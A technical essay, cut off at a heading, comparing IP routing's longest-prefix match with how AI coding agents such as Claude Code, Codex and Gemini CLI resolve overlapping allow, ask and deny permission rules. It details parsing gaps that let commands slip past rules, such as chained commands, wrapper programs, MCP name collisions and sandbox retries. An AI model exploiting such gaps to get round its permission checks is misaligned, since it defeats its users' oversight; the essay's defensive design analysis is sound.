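# Specific rules and default rules in AI agent permissions, compared with IP routing

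## How a router picks a route and how an agent's tool call is authorised

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that carries out actions the model requests, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. Each request is a *tool call*. Models make mistakes, and text they read can mislead them, so agent products commonly let users write *permission rules*. Each rule has a pattern that matches some tool calls and an effect that lets those calls run, blocks them or holds them until a person approves.

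Rules like these overlap. For example, a user may allow all git commands but block one of them. Rules also leave gaps, because nobody can list in advance every command a model might generate. The designer of an agent therefore has to decide which rule applies when several match a call, and what happens when none does.

Internet routing involved the same two problems long before AI agents existed. A router forwards packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, by looking up each packet's destination in a table whose entries overlap and may not cover every address. The router uses the most specific entry that matches. If no other entry matches, it uses the *default route*, an entry that matches every address. How far this method applies to agents depends on the details of both routing and tool-call authorisation.

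### Longest prefix match and the default route

An Internet Protocol (IP) version 4 address is a 32-bit number, written as four decimal numbers of eight bits each, such as 10.144.2.5. A *prefix* stands for the block of all addresses that begin with the same bits. It is written as an address, a slash and the number of leading bits they share. Each additional bit halves the block. According to *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)* (Fuller and Li, 2006), 0.0.0.0/0 holds all 4,294,967,296 addresses, a /16 holds 65,536 and a /28 holds 16.

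Suppose a router's forwarding table has three entries. The next hop is the neighbouring router that receives the packet.

| Prefix | Addresses in the block | Next hop |
|---|---|---|
| 10.144.2.0/28 | 16 | router A |
| 10.144.0.0/16 | 65,536 | router B |
| 0.0.0.0/0 (default route) | 4,294,967,296 | router C |

A packet arrives for 10.144.2.5. Baker (1995), in *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers*, describes the lookup as a process of elimination that starts with the whole table. The first step, basic match, throws out every entry whose prefix disagrees with the address. Written as arithmetic, an entry with prefix p and length L matches an address a when

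⌊a / 2^(32−L)⌋ = ⌊p / 2^(32−L)⌋,

which just means that the first L bits are the same. The /16 passes because both numbers start with 10.144. The /28 agrees through 10.144.2, which accounts for 24 bits, and the other four come from the last number: 5 is 00000101 in binary and 0 is 00000000, so the first four digits agree. The default route passes too. With L = 0 there are no bits to compare, and both sides of the equation come to zero for any address whatever.

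All three entries pass the first step, so the router goes on to the second, keeps the entry with the largest L, which is the /28, and sends the packet to router A. This rule is called *longest prefix match*. A packet for 10.144.2.20 doesn't match the /28, because 20 is 00010100 in binary and its fourth digit differs from the prefix's. Its longest match is the /16, so it goes to router B. An address such as 128.12.0.7 is in neither block and matches only the default route, so its packet goes to router C. Two different prefixes of equal length can never match the same address, so length alone is enough to pick a prefix. If a table holds two routes to the same prefix, Baker's later steps compare other properties, such as each route's metric.

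A router handles the default route with the same comparison of prefix lengths that settles conflicts between entries. Baker defines the default route as "the route whose prefix length is zero". It matches every address because it fixes no bits, and it loses to every other match because every other prefix is longer, so the router uses it only for traffic that no other entry covers.

If the operator deletes the default route, no entry in the table matches the packet for 128.12.0.7. Baker requires the router to discard the packet and return an error through ICMP, the protocol routers use to report problems to senders. A router always drops packets it cannot match, and a default route is an entry someone adds so that every packet has a match. Fuller and Li require every implementation to accept a 0.0.0.0/0 route, but they say a router should announce one to other networks only if explicitly configured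 to.

A specific rule also lets one organisation override another's broad rule. Fuller and Li describe a customer that moves to a new internet provider but keeps its old addresses, which lie inside the old provider's block. The new provider announces the customer's smaller block. Routers choose that block because its prefix is longer, so the old provider does not have to change its own entry. This is convenient in routing but less clearly welcome in permissions, where an administrator who blocks something broadly may not want a file in somebody's project to reopen part of it.

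### From the model's request to a decision

OpenAI's *Function calling* defines a tool call as a special kind of response from the model. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a weather lookup with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the code and sends back the output, and the model then either answers or makes another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop, in which the model "never runs anything on its own". For a coding agent, the tool is often a shell, which executes typed commands, and the argument is the text of a command.

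The software around the model evaluates permission rules after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do but not what the software permits. A rule that matches a call therefore applies even when the model has misunderstood its task. However, some tools, such as Anthropic's own web search, run on the vendor's servers, and the result usually exists by the time the developer's application sees the call. A check inside the application comes too late for these tools, so the developer controls them mainly by enabling them or leaving them out.

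A rule can have one of three effects:

- *Allow*: the call runs without anyone's approval.
- *Ask*: the call waits until a person approves or refuses it.
- *Deny*: the software blocks the call.

An agent can continue after one of its tool calls is denied. According to *Permissions*, Docker's documentation for its agent software, a blocked tool returns an error to the agent. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) prints part of a log in which an agent tried to read material that its role did not permit. The software dropped the call and returned the reason as the tool's result, so the model could take the refusal into account in its next step. When the software asks the user for permission, the answer can become a rule. Claude Code's prompt for the command "npm test" offers "yes", "no" and a "yes" that also saves a permission for all commands beginning with "npm test".

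*Agentao* (2026) writes the whole decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

Here T is the system of tools, A is the space of possible arguments, Σ is the running agent's current state, and P is the policy in force. The effect "prompt" is the one called "ask" above. A router's lookup takes a much smaller input, one 32-bit number and a table.

The software computes the function in four steps. First, it reads the call, turning the raw request into a form that patterns can match. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, this step produces a tool type and a few typed parameters. A router has almost nothing to do here because the destination address sits in a fixed place in every packet, whereas a shell command may contain several commands joined together. Second, the software finds the rules that match, which corresponds to Baker's basic match. Third, it chooses among them. It can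 use the narrowest rule, as in longest match, or choose by strictest effect, position in a list or priority number. Fourth, if no rule matched, it applies a preset outcome, its *fallback*, just as a router discards a packet that has no route.

Real products do not always keep the steps separate. In Anthropic's software kit for agent developers, a call passes in order through hooks (small programs that the developer attaches), deny rules, ask rules, a "permission mode", allow rules and a function that the developer supplies for calls still undecided. Because the mode comes before the allow rules, it can approve calls that are not on the allow list. For example, if a developer allows only the file-reading tool but also selects the mode that bypasses permission prompts, calls to the shell and editing tools still run, apart from a few protected actions.

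*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares three ways to implement this sequence in code. A single function is exact, but a reviewer must read all of it to learn the order. A chain of named steps is easier to read, as long as nobody disturbs the order when changing it. Numeric priorities are flexible but easy to get wrong.

### Ordering and fallback are separate choices

How the software chooses among matching rules and what it does when no rule matches are separate design decisions. The question "default route or default deny?" combines them.

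Docker's agent shows this most clearly, because it always checks its rules in the same order while the fallback changes. It checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If no rule matches a call, the agent falls back on a "safety mode", which the user picks from four options. When an unmatched command is one the software classifies as destructive, such as a forced deletion, the strict and balanced modes prompt the user, restricted mode blocks the command, and autonomous mode runs it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* show a similar arrangement for Claude Code, with lists of allow, ask and deny rules followed by a separate line for the default mode.

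Two systems can also share a default but differ in which matching rule they apply. OpenCode, another coding agent, applies the last matching rule in the list and shows a permission prompt if no rule matches. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and applies the most restrictive matching rule. It also shows a permission prompt if no rule matches.

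A permission system can give precedence to the most specific matching rule and also deny access when no rule applies. Datasette, a web tool for publishing databases, does both. A router without a default route works the same way.

A catch-all rule matches every call and is considered alongside the other rules, whereas a fallback applies only when no rule matches. The two often produce the same result. The distinction matters little under longest prefix match, because the default route has a prefix of length zero and is used only when no other entry matches. A catch-all rule may behave quite differently in a permission system that doesn't rank rules this way. Claude Code, for example, gives deny rules precedence over allow rules, however narrow the allow rule is, so a catch-all deny rule would block every call.

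### Where to send a packet, whether to act

The main weakness of the comparison is that a route determines where a packet goes, while a permission determines whether an action happens at all.

Routers can also make the second kind of decision, mostly through packet filtering, which Baker treats as separate from route selection. An operator supplies either an include list of traffic to forward or an exclude list of traffic to drop. The router can answer a filtered packet with the error "communication administratively prohibited", which is distinct from the error for an unreachable network. These filters resemble permission rules more than routes do. Filtering and route selection are not completely separate, though, because a routing table can also contain refusals. *ip-route(8)*, the manual page for a Linux routing command, lists route types named "unreachable", "blackhole" and "prohibit",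 all of which discard the packets they match. Longest prefix match ranks these routes like any other entry.

The effects of permission rules can be ranked by caution, with deny at the top and allow at the bottom, so designers can let the most cautious matching rule win instead of the most specific one. A routing table cannot work this way, because sending a packet to router A is no stricter or safer than sending it to router B. Routes also have no true counterpart to ask. The nearest may be the default route, which typically passes a packet to another router that does its own lookup, somewhat as an agent refers a doubtful call to a person. A catch-all allow rule, by contrast, permits the call without referring it to anyone.

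A wrongly authorised tool call can also be harder to undo than a routing mistake. The sender can often resend a packet that was misrouted and lost, but a command that deletes a database will already have deleted it by the time anyone checks the rule that allowed it.

### The running example

One short list of rules and four calls are enough to compare the different designs. The rules govern an agent's shell commands.

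| Rule | Pattern | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | `*` | ask |
| R1 | `git *` | allow |
| R2 | `git push *` | deny |
| R3 | `git push origin docs` | allow |

An asterisk stands for any text, and a pattern without one matches only that exact command. Git records the history of a project's files, and `git push` sends changes from the user's machine to a shared copy, named "origin" by convention. R0 is a catch-all rule. Each later pattern covers part of what the one before it covers, much as the /28 above lies inside the /16 and the /16 inside 0.0.0.0/0. Apart from R3, which adds an exception to an exception, the list resembles one that OpenCode's *Permissions* presents as a common setup, which asks about shell commands in general, allows two git commands for inspecting files and denies pushes.

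| Call | Command | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | `git status` | show which files have changed |
| C2 | `git push origin main` | publish changes to the project's main branch |
| C3 | `git push origin docs` | publish changes to a branch for documentation |
| C4 | `terraform apply` | create, change or delete cloud infrastructure to fit a configuration |

C4 stands for a command that the list's author did not think of. No rule names it, and only R0 matches it.

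## Reading the tool call before any rule is applied

Two packets for the same destination carry the same 32 bits in the same place, so a router has nothing to interpret. Tool calls can express the same action in different ways. In a shell, options can come in a different order, quotation marks can surround a word, and a command can use a program's name or its full path. One file can have several paths. A single line can also hold several commands, and any of them can start programs that the line does not mention.

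Suppose a model requests the line `git status && terraform apply`. The `&&` tells the shell to run the second command if the first succeeds. If software compares the whole line with the rules in the running example, the line matches R1, `git *`. If the narrowest match decides, the line runs and terraform changes the infrastructure, although nobody allowed a terraform command. Software that splits the line first finds two commands, C1 and C4. Only R0 matches C4, so the software prompts the user.

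*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* classifies this as a "two readers" failure, in which two components interpret the same thing differently. In one of its cases, a developer had written a reader to find the name of a command, and the agent software later used it to approve commands. The reader and the shell had different rules for what belonged to a word, so a form that the reader treated as harmless was a different command in the shell.

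### Splitting a line into commands

Claude Code splits a line at line breaks and at the operators that join commands, such as `&&`, `;` and `|`. Splitting correctly depends on shell grammar. For example, the `&&` in `git commit -m "fix && test"` is part of the message, and GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* requires software to ignore operators inside quotation marks. When Claude Code applies deny and ask rules, it also looks for commands nested inside others, such as those in a loop body.

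Next, Claude Code strips wrappers, which are programs that run another program. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs `npm test` and stops it after 30 seconds, so a rule for `npm test` should cover it. The list of wrappers is short, users can't change it, and it leaves out some tools that run whatever follows them, such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`. An allow rule for everything that begins with `devbox run` therefore covers any command, so Anthropic advises users to name the inner command in the rule too. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the rules on editing, as though the agent had written it directly.

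Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares lists instead of text. It treats C2 as the list `git`, `push`, `origin`, `main`, and a rule's pattern is a list that must match from the start. Each item must equal a whole argument, so extra spaces make no difference and a rule for `ls` can't match the program `lsof`. (In Claude Code, `ls*` matches both, and a user who wants only `ls` has to write `ls *`.) Argument order still matters, since an option between two words of the pattern prevents a match.

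A model often gives Codex a short shell script instead of a single command. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits the script only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection to a file, Codex treats it as one call to `bash` with the entire script as an argument. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is right for allow rules because a rule that allows `git add` cannot match a call to `bash`. But a rule that forbids a command inside the script doesn't match that call either, so Codex has to rely on its sandbox and approval prompts instead.

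In OpenCode's preview documentation from July 2026, shell rules matched "the complete raw shell command string". Under that version, the running example's list would have allowed `git status && terraform apply`, because R1 is the last rule that matches the line and OpenCode applies the last match. By November, OpenCode had a scanner that extracts the separate commands and compares the text of each one with the rules. If the syntax is malformed, or the line builds commands dynamically in a way the scanner can't safely analyse, OpenCode returns an error and runs nothing. Claude Code, by contrast, asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and doesn't treat the command as read-only. It also asks about every command longer than 10,000 characters, the limit of what its analysis can parse.

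Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, turns a call's arguments into JSON, a text format for structured data, and tests that string against the rule's pattern. C1 becomes something like `{"command":"git status"}`. This lets one mechanism handle the arguments of any tool, but the symbol that normally anchors a pattern to the start of a text matches the start of the JSON string, not the start of the command. Google's *Policy engine* recommends avoiding that symbol. Gemini CLI also splits chained commands. It blocks the whole line if any part is disallowed, according to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*. A redirection triggers a request for confirmation even when a rule matches the command, unless that rule explicitly allows redirection.

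### File paths, web addresses and tool names

A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another location. Suppose an agent may read anything in a project folder but nothing in `~/.ssh`, where users keep login keys, and the project contains a link named `key` that leads to one of those keys. If the model requests that link, the path is inside the project but the file is outside it. Claude Code follows the link, checks both locations and blocks the read. If a file passes the check, the tool confirms when opening it that the path still leads to the approved location, because a link could have changed since the check.

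People can also misread paths in the rules. Claude Code interprets a path with a single leading slash relative to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a user's personal settings, a deny rule for `/secrets/**` blocks a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`, but not the one in the user's project. This behavior is documented, but a rule author who expects an absolute path will protect the wrong folder.

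For web addresses, Claude Code's fetch tool reduces the address to its host name and ignores capitalization and a trailing dot. A rule for `example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`, which needs a rule for `*.example.com`. A wildcard at the end of a name does not match across dots, so `example.*` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, which a stranger could register. OpenCode instead compares its rules with the full address. Neither method helps when the agent fetches a page with a shell program, because the address is then just one argument in a line of text. Anthropic calls shell patterns meant to constrain arguments "fragile" and suggests denying the shell's download programs and allowing chosen domains through the fetch tool.

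Tool names are mostly easy to read when the tools are built into the agent. Many agents also use tools from outside programs that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting such programs to models. The agent combines the name of the MCP server with the name of the tool. Gemini CLI joins the two names with an underscore, adds the prefix `mcp_`, and later treats the first underscore after the prefix as the boundary between them. A tool named `search` on a server named `my_server` becomes `mcp_my_server_search`, which the software reads as the tool `server_search` on a server named `my`. Google warns that wildcard rules and security policies can "fail silently" as a result, and tells users to put hyphens instead of underscores in server names. A silent failure is especially bad for a deny rule, because its author sees no sign of the problem until the agent makes a call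 that the rule should have stopped.

Claude Code joins the names with double underscores, which makes collisions rarer but doesn't rule them out. If a server is called `reports__v2`, a rule for `mcp__reports` could refer to that server or to another one named `reports`. Claude Code applies an allow rule only to `reports`, but applies a deny or ask rule to both servers.

### Narrow readings for allow rules, broad ones for deny rules

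Claude Code treats many other ambiguous cases the same way. The last row of the table covers lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, where an entry without brackets can be read as an address alone or as an address followed by a port number.

| What Claude Code reads | To allow | To deny |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands in one line | every command must qualify | one matching command is enough |
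| A path through a symbolic link | the requested path and the real location must both match | either one is enough |
| A variable set in front of a command | the rule looks past known-safe variables only | the rule looks past any variable |
| A folder pattern such as `src/**` | the folder directly under the current one | a folder of that name at any depth below |
| An ambiguous IPv6 address | one narrow reading, or none | every possible reading |

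A little set notation shows why this errs towards refusal. Let S be the set of things the software finds in a call, such as the commands in a line. Let A be everything that qualifies for approval and D everything that a deny or ask rule covers. In a mode that asks before unlisted commands, the call runs without a prompt only if

S ⊆ A and S ∩ D = ∅.

If the software puts an extra item into S by mistake, both conditions become harder to meet. This can cause a needless prompt or refusal but can never get a call approved. If the software misses an item, the conditions become easier to meet, and a call that should have waited may run. So when a designer is unsure whether a piece of text is a command, it is safer to count it as one.

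*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* argues that approving and refusing commands need separate readers, because approval requires an exact reading of what the shell will do, while refusal has to catch anything that might be dangerous. For the approving reader, it describes two ways to define a simple command. One is to list unsafe syntax, which causes fewer prompts but lets through any syntax missing from the list. The other is to define a small grammar of accepted forms and ask the user about everything else. The paper recommends testing the approving reader by inserting control characters and space-like characters at every word boundary of each approved form and checking that no variant runs without the user being asked.

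The drawback is more prompts for odd but harmless commands, and users who see too many may switch to a more permissive mode. Exact reading is also hard. The catalogue is based on Crewroom, a desktop agent built by the same author, who judged that the agent failed this requirement.

### What a sandbox enforces

Even perfect parsing of a command's text can't determine what the program will do. The line `npm test` looks the same whatever the project's test script contains, and an agent that is allowed to edit the project can usually edit that script. A program can also be started in ways that the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule on shell commands covers the form that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It refers users to the sandbox for limits that have to hold.

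A sandbox restricts the running process. OpenAI describes it as an environment in which the operating system launches a command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts inherits the same limits. Whenever one of these processes tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system checks the attempt, regardless of how the original command was worded.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. They can still read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks those. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each host name against a list, which starts empty. The sandbox also protects Claude Code's own settings files, because a command that could edit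 them could give itself more permissions.

When C2, `git push origin main`, uses an encrypted web connection, it has to reach the server that holds the shared copy. If that server isn't on the list, the connection waits for a decision in the ordinary interactive modes, however the model phrased the command. But a user who approves the server for C3, the harmless push to the documentation branch, also allows the connection for C2. The proxy checks the host name and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so the branch doesn't affect the decision. This sandbox can't make the distinction that R2 and R3 make, which is one reason to keep rules on the command's text even where a sandbox is available.

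The sandbox also covers only some of the agent's actions. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, explains that the agent can reach the same files in two ways. Its built-in file tools run inside Claude Code and follow permission rules, while shell commands and their child processes run under the sandbox. Blocking a folder in the sandbox settings therefore does not stop the built-in reading tool from opening files there, and the guide calls believing that it does the most common mistake. Local MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can make it refuse to start.

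Rules that match a command's text can also let it run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and Anthropic notes that an allow rule matching the command approves the retry without a prompt. In Codex, "allow" means permission to run outside the sandbox from the start. An overly broad allow rule can therefore remove the protection that would have limited what a misread command could do. Claude Code users can prevent this by disabling the retry or by adding an ask rule for it, which takes precedence over the allow rule.

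A sandbox also has reading problems, though fewer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that a typical sandbox profile applies to paths rather than files, so a profile that protects a file must also forbid moving or renaming it and the folders above it. This advice rests largely on the author's reasoning, because the assessment of Crewroom did not test it.

Without a sandbox, the outcome depends on the first reading of the tool call, because the agent can choose only among the rules that matched, however it orders them. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule for commands beginning with `git push` misses a push written another way. In the running example, such a push matches R0. If it begins with `git`, it also matches R1, and an agent that applies the narrowest or last matching rule lets it run. An agent that applies the strictest matching rule asks the user, but only because the list includes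 R0. None of these agents blocks the push, because it does not match R2.

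## Why one longest match always exists for addresses but not for tool calls

A user can write both `git push *` and `git * main` as rules. Both patterns match C2, the push to the main branch, and neither is narrower than the other. A short proof shows that this problem never arises in a router that looks only at destination addresses.

### Prefixes are nested or disjoint

Suppose an address a lies in two blocks, P with prefix p/L and Q with prefix q/M, where L is no larger than M.

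1. Because a lies in P, its first L bits are the first L bits of p.
2. Because a lies in Q, its first M bits are the first M bits of q.
3. L is no larger than M, so p and q agree in their first L bits.
4. Every other address in Q begins with the first M bits of q. It therefore begins with the first L bits of p, which puts it in P.

If two address blocks share even one address, one block lies entirely inside the other.

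All the prefixes that match a packet contain its destination address, so any two of them are nested. From shortest to longest, they form a chain in which each block contains the next. Two members of equal length would be the same block, so the chain has exactly one longest member. In *Source-specific routing*, Boutier and Chroboczek (2014) describe the set of matching prefixes as either empty or totally ordered.

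The proof assumes only that a prefix fixes positions from the start, without gaps, so it works for characters or words as well as for bits. This is why the patterns in the running example nest. Each one either matches one exact command or has a single asterisk, at the end.

### Comparing rules by the calls they match

A general definition of "more specific" has to compare what the patterns match, because their length can mislead. Write M(r) for the set of calls that rule r matches. Then r is more specific than s if

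M(r) ⊊ M(s),

meaning that s matches every call r matches, and at least one more.

The Go programming language's web server library uses this definition to choose among patterns for web addresses, in which braces mark a wildcard. *Routing Enhancements for Go 1.22* (Amsterdam, 2024) explains why the Go team rejected simpler rules. If the longest pattern won, `/posts/latest` would beat `/posts/{id}` but lose to `/posts/{identifier}`, although the wildcard's name has no effect on what it matches. Choosing the pattern with the most fixed text before its first wildcard fails too, because `/users/{u}/posts/latest` and `/users/{u}/posts/{id}` would tie.

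The subset relation is only a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The two git patterns are an unranked pair:

| Command | `git push *` | `git * main` |
|---|---|---|
| `git push origin docs` | matches | no match |
| `git push origin main` | matches | matches |
| `git checkout main` | no match | matches |

If `git push *` denies and `git * main` allows, specificity doesn't determine which rule applies to C2. Claude Code accepts an asterisk anywhere in a shell rule, but it doesn't order rules by specificity, so it doesn't need to decide which of the two is more specific. Anthropic discourages `git * main` as an allow rule because the asterisk also matches options placed before the subcommand, including `-c`, which can make git run a program named in the command. Claude Code warns at startup when it finds such a rule.

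### Rules with two fields

Unranked pairs can also appear when every pattern is a prefix, once rules have two fields. Suppose one rule denies a particular agent access to all files, and another allows all agents to read `notes.txt`. When that agent tries to read `notes.txt`, both rules match, but neither contains the other, because the deny rule is narrower about the agent and the allow rule is narrower about the file.

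Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, call this a *two-dimensional conflict*. In their example from Windows file permissions, one rule denies a user named Lance access to a folder, while another allows a group that includes him to access a spreadsheet in that folder.

Boutier and Chroboczek describe the same thing for routes that depend on a packet's destination d and its source s. A pair (d₁, s₁) conflicts with (d₂, s₂) exactly when

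d₁ ⊊ d₂ and s₂ ⊊ s₁, or d₂ ⊊ d₁ and s₁ ⊊ s₂.

Eppstein and Muthukrishnan, in *Internet Packet Filter Management and Rectangle Geometry*, treat each two-field rule as a rectangle, with source addresses along one side and destination addresses along the other. Two prefixes on a single line are either nested or separate, but a tall, thin rectangle can cross a short, wide one, and every packet in the overlap matches both rules.

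### What networks did about it

Network engineers encountered crossing rules when they began to filter packets by source as well as destination. Chapman's 1992 paper *Network (In)Security Through IP Packet Filtering* compared routers that applied filter rules in the administrator's order with routers that re-sorted them by specificity. In its example, a company blocks the internet from its network but opens one subnet, 123.45.6.0/24, to a partner university. Part of the university's network is known for break-ins, so the administrator adds a rule to block that part.

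| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135.79.0.0/16 | 123.45.6.0/24 | permit |
| B | 135.79.99.0/24 | 123.45.0.0/16 | deny |
| C | 0.0.0.0/0 | 0.0.0.0/0 | deny |

A packet from 135.79.99.1 to 123.45.6.1 matches all three rules. The administrator wants the shared subnet open to the whole university, and rule A, which comes first in the written order, permits the packet. A router that sorts rules by the number of fixed source bits, and only then by destination bits, tries B first and drops the packet. Sorting by the total number of fixed bits doesn't decide between A and B, because each fixes 40. If A dropped packets and B permitted them, sorting by source bits first would let through a packet that the written order drops.

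Chapman also points out that B was never needed, since C already blocks everything B was meant to block. Without B, both kinds of router handle the example correctly. He concludes that re-sorting makes a hard job harder, and that administrators are more likely to write correct filters when the router keeps their order. He bases this on one example and does not measure administrators' errors.

Explicit ranking became the usual way to choose among matching rules in *packet classification*, which matches packets against rules with several fields. Eppstein and Muthukrishnan give every filter a priority number, and the matching filter with the highest priority applies. *Virtual Switch Packet Classification* calls this "priority-based matching" and distinguishes it from longest-prefix matching. Routers kept longest-prefix matching for ordinary forwarding, which uses only one field, but not for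 filters.

Written order is less useful when rules come from several networks and arrive at different times. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for filters that networks send to one another, therefore derives the order from the rules' contents, so that every router gets the same one. It compares destination prefixes, then source prefixes, then protocol, ports and other fields. Between nested prefixes, the more specific one goes first. For most other fields, the standard compares the encoded values as strings of bytes, which always produces an order but does not necessarily put the narrower rule first.

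### Counting fixed characters or words

A designer who wants to keep specificity for tool calls could count the fixed characters in each pattern and apply the rule with the highest count. This nearly works for nested patterns, because the wider pattern can't have more fixed characters than the narrower one. If every asterisk in the narrower pattern stands for no text, the result is a command exactly as long as that pattern's fixed text, and the wider pattern must match that command too. But the counts can be equal. For example, `git` and `git*` both have three fixed characters, even though `git` is narrower because it matches only one command.

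A small matching convention can make a character count rank a broader pattern above an exact rule. In Claude Code, `ls *` also matches a bare `ls`. The pattern has three fixed characters, including the space, while the exact rule `ls` has two.

For crossing patterns the count has no meaning at all. Suppose `git push *` denies and the other rule allows every git command that ends in a certain branch name:

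| Allow rule | Its fixed characters | Fixed characters in `git push *` | Pushing that branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git * dev` | 8 | 9 | blocked |
| `git * main` | 9 | 9 | undecided |
| `git * master` | 11 | 9 | runs |

Whether the agent may push a branch depends on the length of the branch's name. Each of the three allow rules matches both a `git push` and a `git checkout` of its branch, so none is a subset of `git push *`.

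Counting words has the same fault. `git * origin main` fixes three words and `git push *` fixes two, so an allow rule with the first pattern would let C2 through. But the first pattern isn't narrower than the second, because it also matches `git fetch origin main`.

### Ranking the fields

Rules with separate fields offer a less arbitrary method, which is to compare one field first and use the next only to break ties. In Boutier and Chroboczek's destination-first ordering, (d₁, s₁) comes before (d₂, s₂) if

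d₁ ⊊ d₂, or d₁ = d₂ and s₁ ⊊ s₂.

Comparing destination prefixes first and then source prefixes always selects one route. The destination prefixes that match a packet are nested, so one of them is the longest. Among routes with that same destination prefix, the matching source prefixes are nested too.

Comparing sources first would work equally well in theory, because the two orderings are symmetric, but there is a practical reason to compare destinations first. Suppose a router has one route to a small network and another to the internet for packets from certain sources. A packet from one of those sources addressed to the small network must take the first route, because no other route reaches that network. The routers in a network must also use the same ordering, or two of them can pass a packet back and forth in a loop.

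Permissions have no such fact about reachability. If the agent field comes first, a rule that lets a trusted agent read everything beats a rule that bars all agents from a key file. If the file field comes first, the key file is safe, but the agent barred from all files can read `notes.txt`. Either order can allow access that a rule's author meant to block. According to Reeder and colleagues, Windows ranks the file or folder above the user when one rule is more specific about the user and the other is more specific about the file or folder.

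Field ranking also requires each field to form a chain by itself. User groups often don't, since one person can belong to two groups, neither of which contains the other.

### Denying or rejecting unranked matches

Reeder and colleagues propose applying the most specific rule when there is one and denying access when there isn't. A policy author who wants to allow access instead can add a rule that is narrow in both fields, such as one that names both Lance and the spreadsheet. For permissions, denying access in these cases seems better than ranking the fields, because an accidental overlap between rules can't grant access.

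"Most specific, otherwise deny" still needs a precise definition when more than two rules match. Consider four rules that all match C2:

- deny `git push *`
- allow `git push origin *`
- deny `git * main`
- allow `git * origin main`

Each allow rule matches a subset of the commands matched by one of the deny rules. If the software discards every matching rule that has a narrower matching rule inside it, only the two allow rules remain and C2 runs. Reeder and colleagues compare every allow rule with every deny rule, and grant access only if some allow rule beats all the denials. Here `git push origin *` beats `git push *` but is unranked against `git * main`, while `git * origin main` beats `git * main` but is unranked against `git push *`, so C2 is denied. Two programmers could therefore implement the same sentence in a manual and get opposite results for C2.

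If two patterns overlap and neither contains the other, Go refuses to accept both. The address `/posts/latest`, for instance, fits `/{resource}/latest` as well as `/posts/{id}`, so a program that registers those two patterns, in either order, stops with an error. This usually happens when the server starts and a developer is there to fix it. But an agent's rules can change during a session, for instance when a user saves an approval. If the new rule overlapped an existing one in this way, an agent that used Go's approach would have to reject the rule or stop working.

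### Adding a rule for every overlap

*Detecting and Resolving Packet Filter Conflicts* (2000) argues that ordering conflicting filters by priority doesn't always work, and proposes adding "resolve filters" for the overlaps. For example, suppose a user wants pushes allowed, other commands that end in `main` denied, and pushes that end in `main` held for approval. Neither order of the first two rules holds those pushes for approval, so the user has to add a third rule. Baboescu and Varghese (2003), in *Fast and scalable conflict detection for packet classifiers*, summarise the earlier paper as showing that position in the list can settle a conflict between nested rules but not, in general, one between rules that only partly overlap.

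Boutier and Chroboczek prove that a two-field routing table is unambiguous exactly when more specific entries cover every conflicting overlap. Their algorithm adds an entry for each conflicting overlap that isn't already covered. If d₁ is the narrower destination and s₂ the narrower source, the new entry is (d₁, s₂), which covers only the overlap. They also prove that these additions never create a conflict that the algorithm hasn't already dealt with.

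The problem is the number of additions. A list of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. In a bad case, half the rules each name one agent and apply to all files, and the other half each name one file and apply to all agents. Every rule in one half then partly overlaps every rule in the other.

| Rules | Pairs to check | Crossings in the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,500 |
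| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 25,000,000 |

Finding overlaps between rules is easier than deciding what effect each overlap should have. For 10,000 five-field packet rules, Baboescu and Varghese put comparing every pair at roughly 250 million memory accesses, and their own algorithm was 40 times faster on a database of 20,000 rules. A computer can easily check a few hundred agent rules, but few people would choose effects for 2,500 overlaps.

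Software can generate the extra rules if it has a way to choose their effects. Boutier and Chroboczek use destination-first ordering to choose them, because many operating systems check the source first and the added routes correct the result. On one router in their test network, the only "real" route in one table was the default, and the algorithm had added all the others as copies. But a permission system that generates rules from a field ranking makes the same decisions as the ranking itself, including the unwanted ones.

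Text patterns are worse, because the overlap of two patterns may not be a single pattern. The commands that match both `git push *` and `git * main` are those that match `git push * main`, plus `git push main`, where the space after `push` is also the space before `main`. Covering the overlap therefore takes two rules.

More than two rules can also overlap. Ten rules of the form `*word*`, each with a different, unrelated word, make 45 pairs. A command that contains three of the words matches the rules for three of those pairs, none narrower than the others, so that combination needs its own rule too. Altogether there are 1,013 combinations of two or more words, and each needs at least one rule.

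### Deciding whether one pattern contains another

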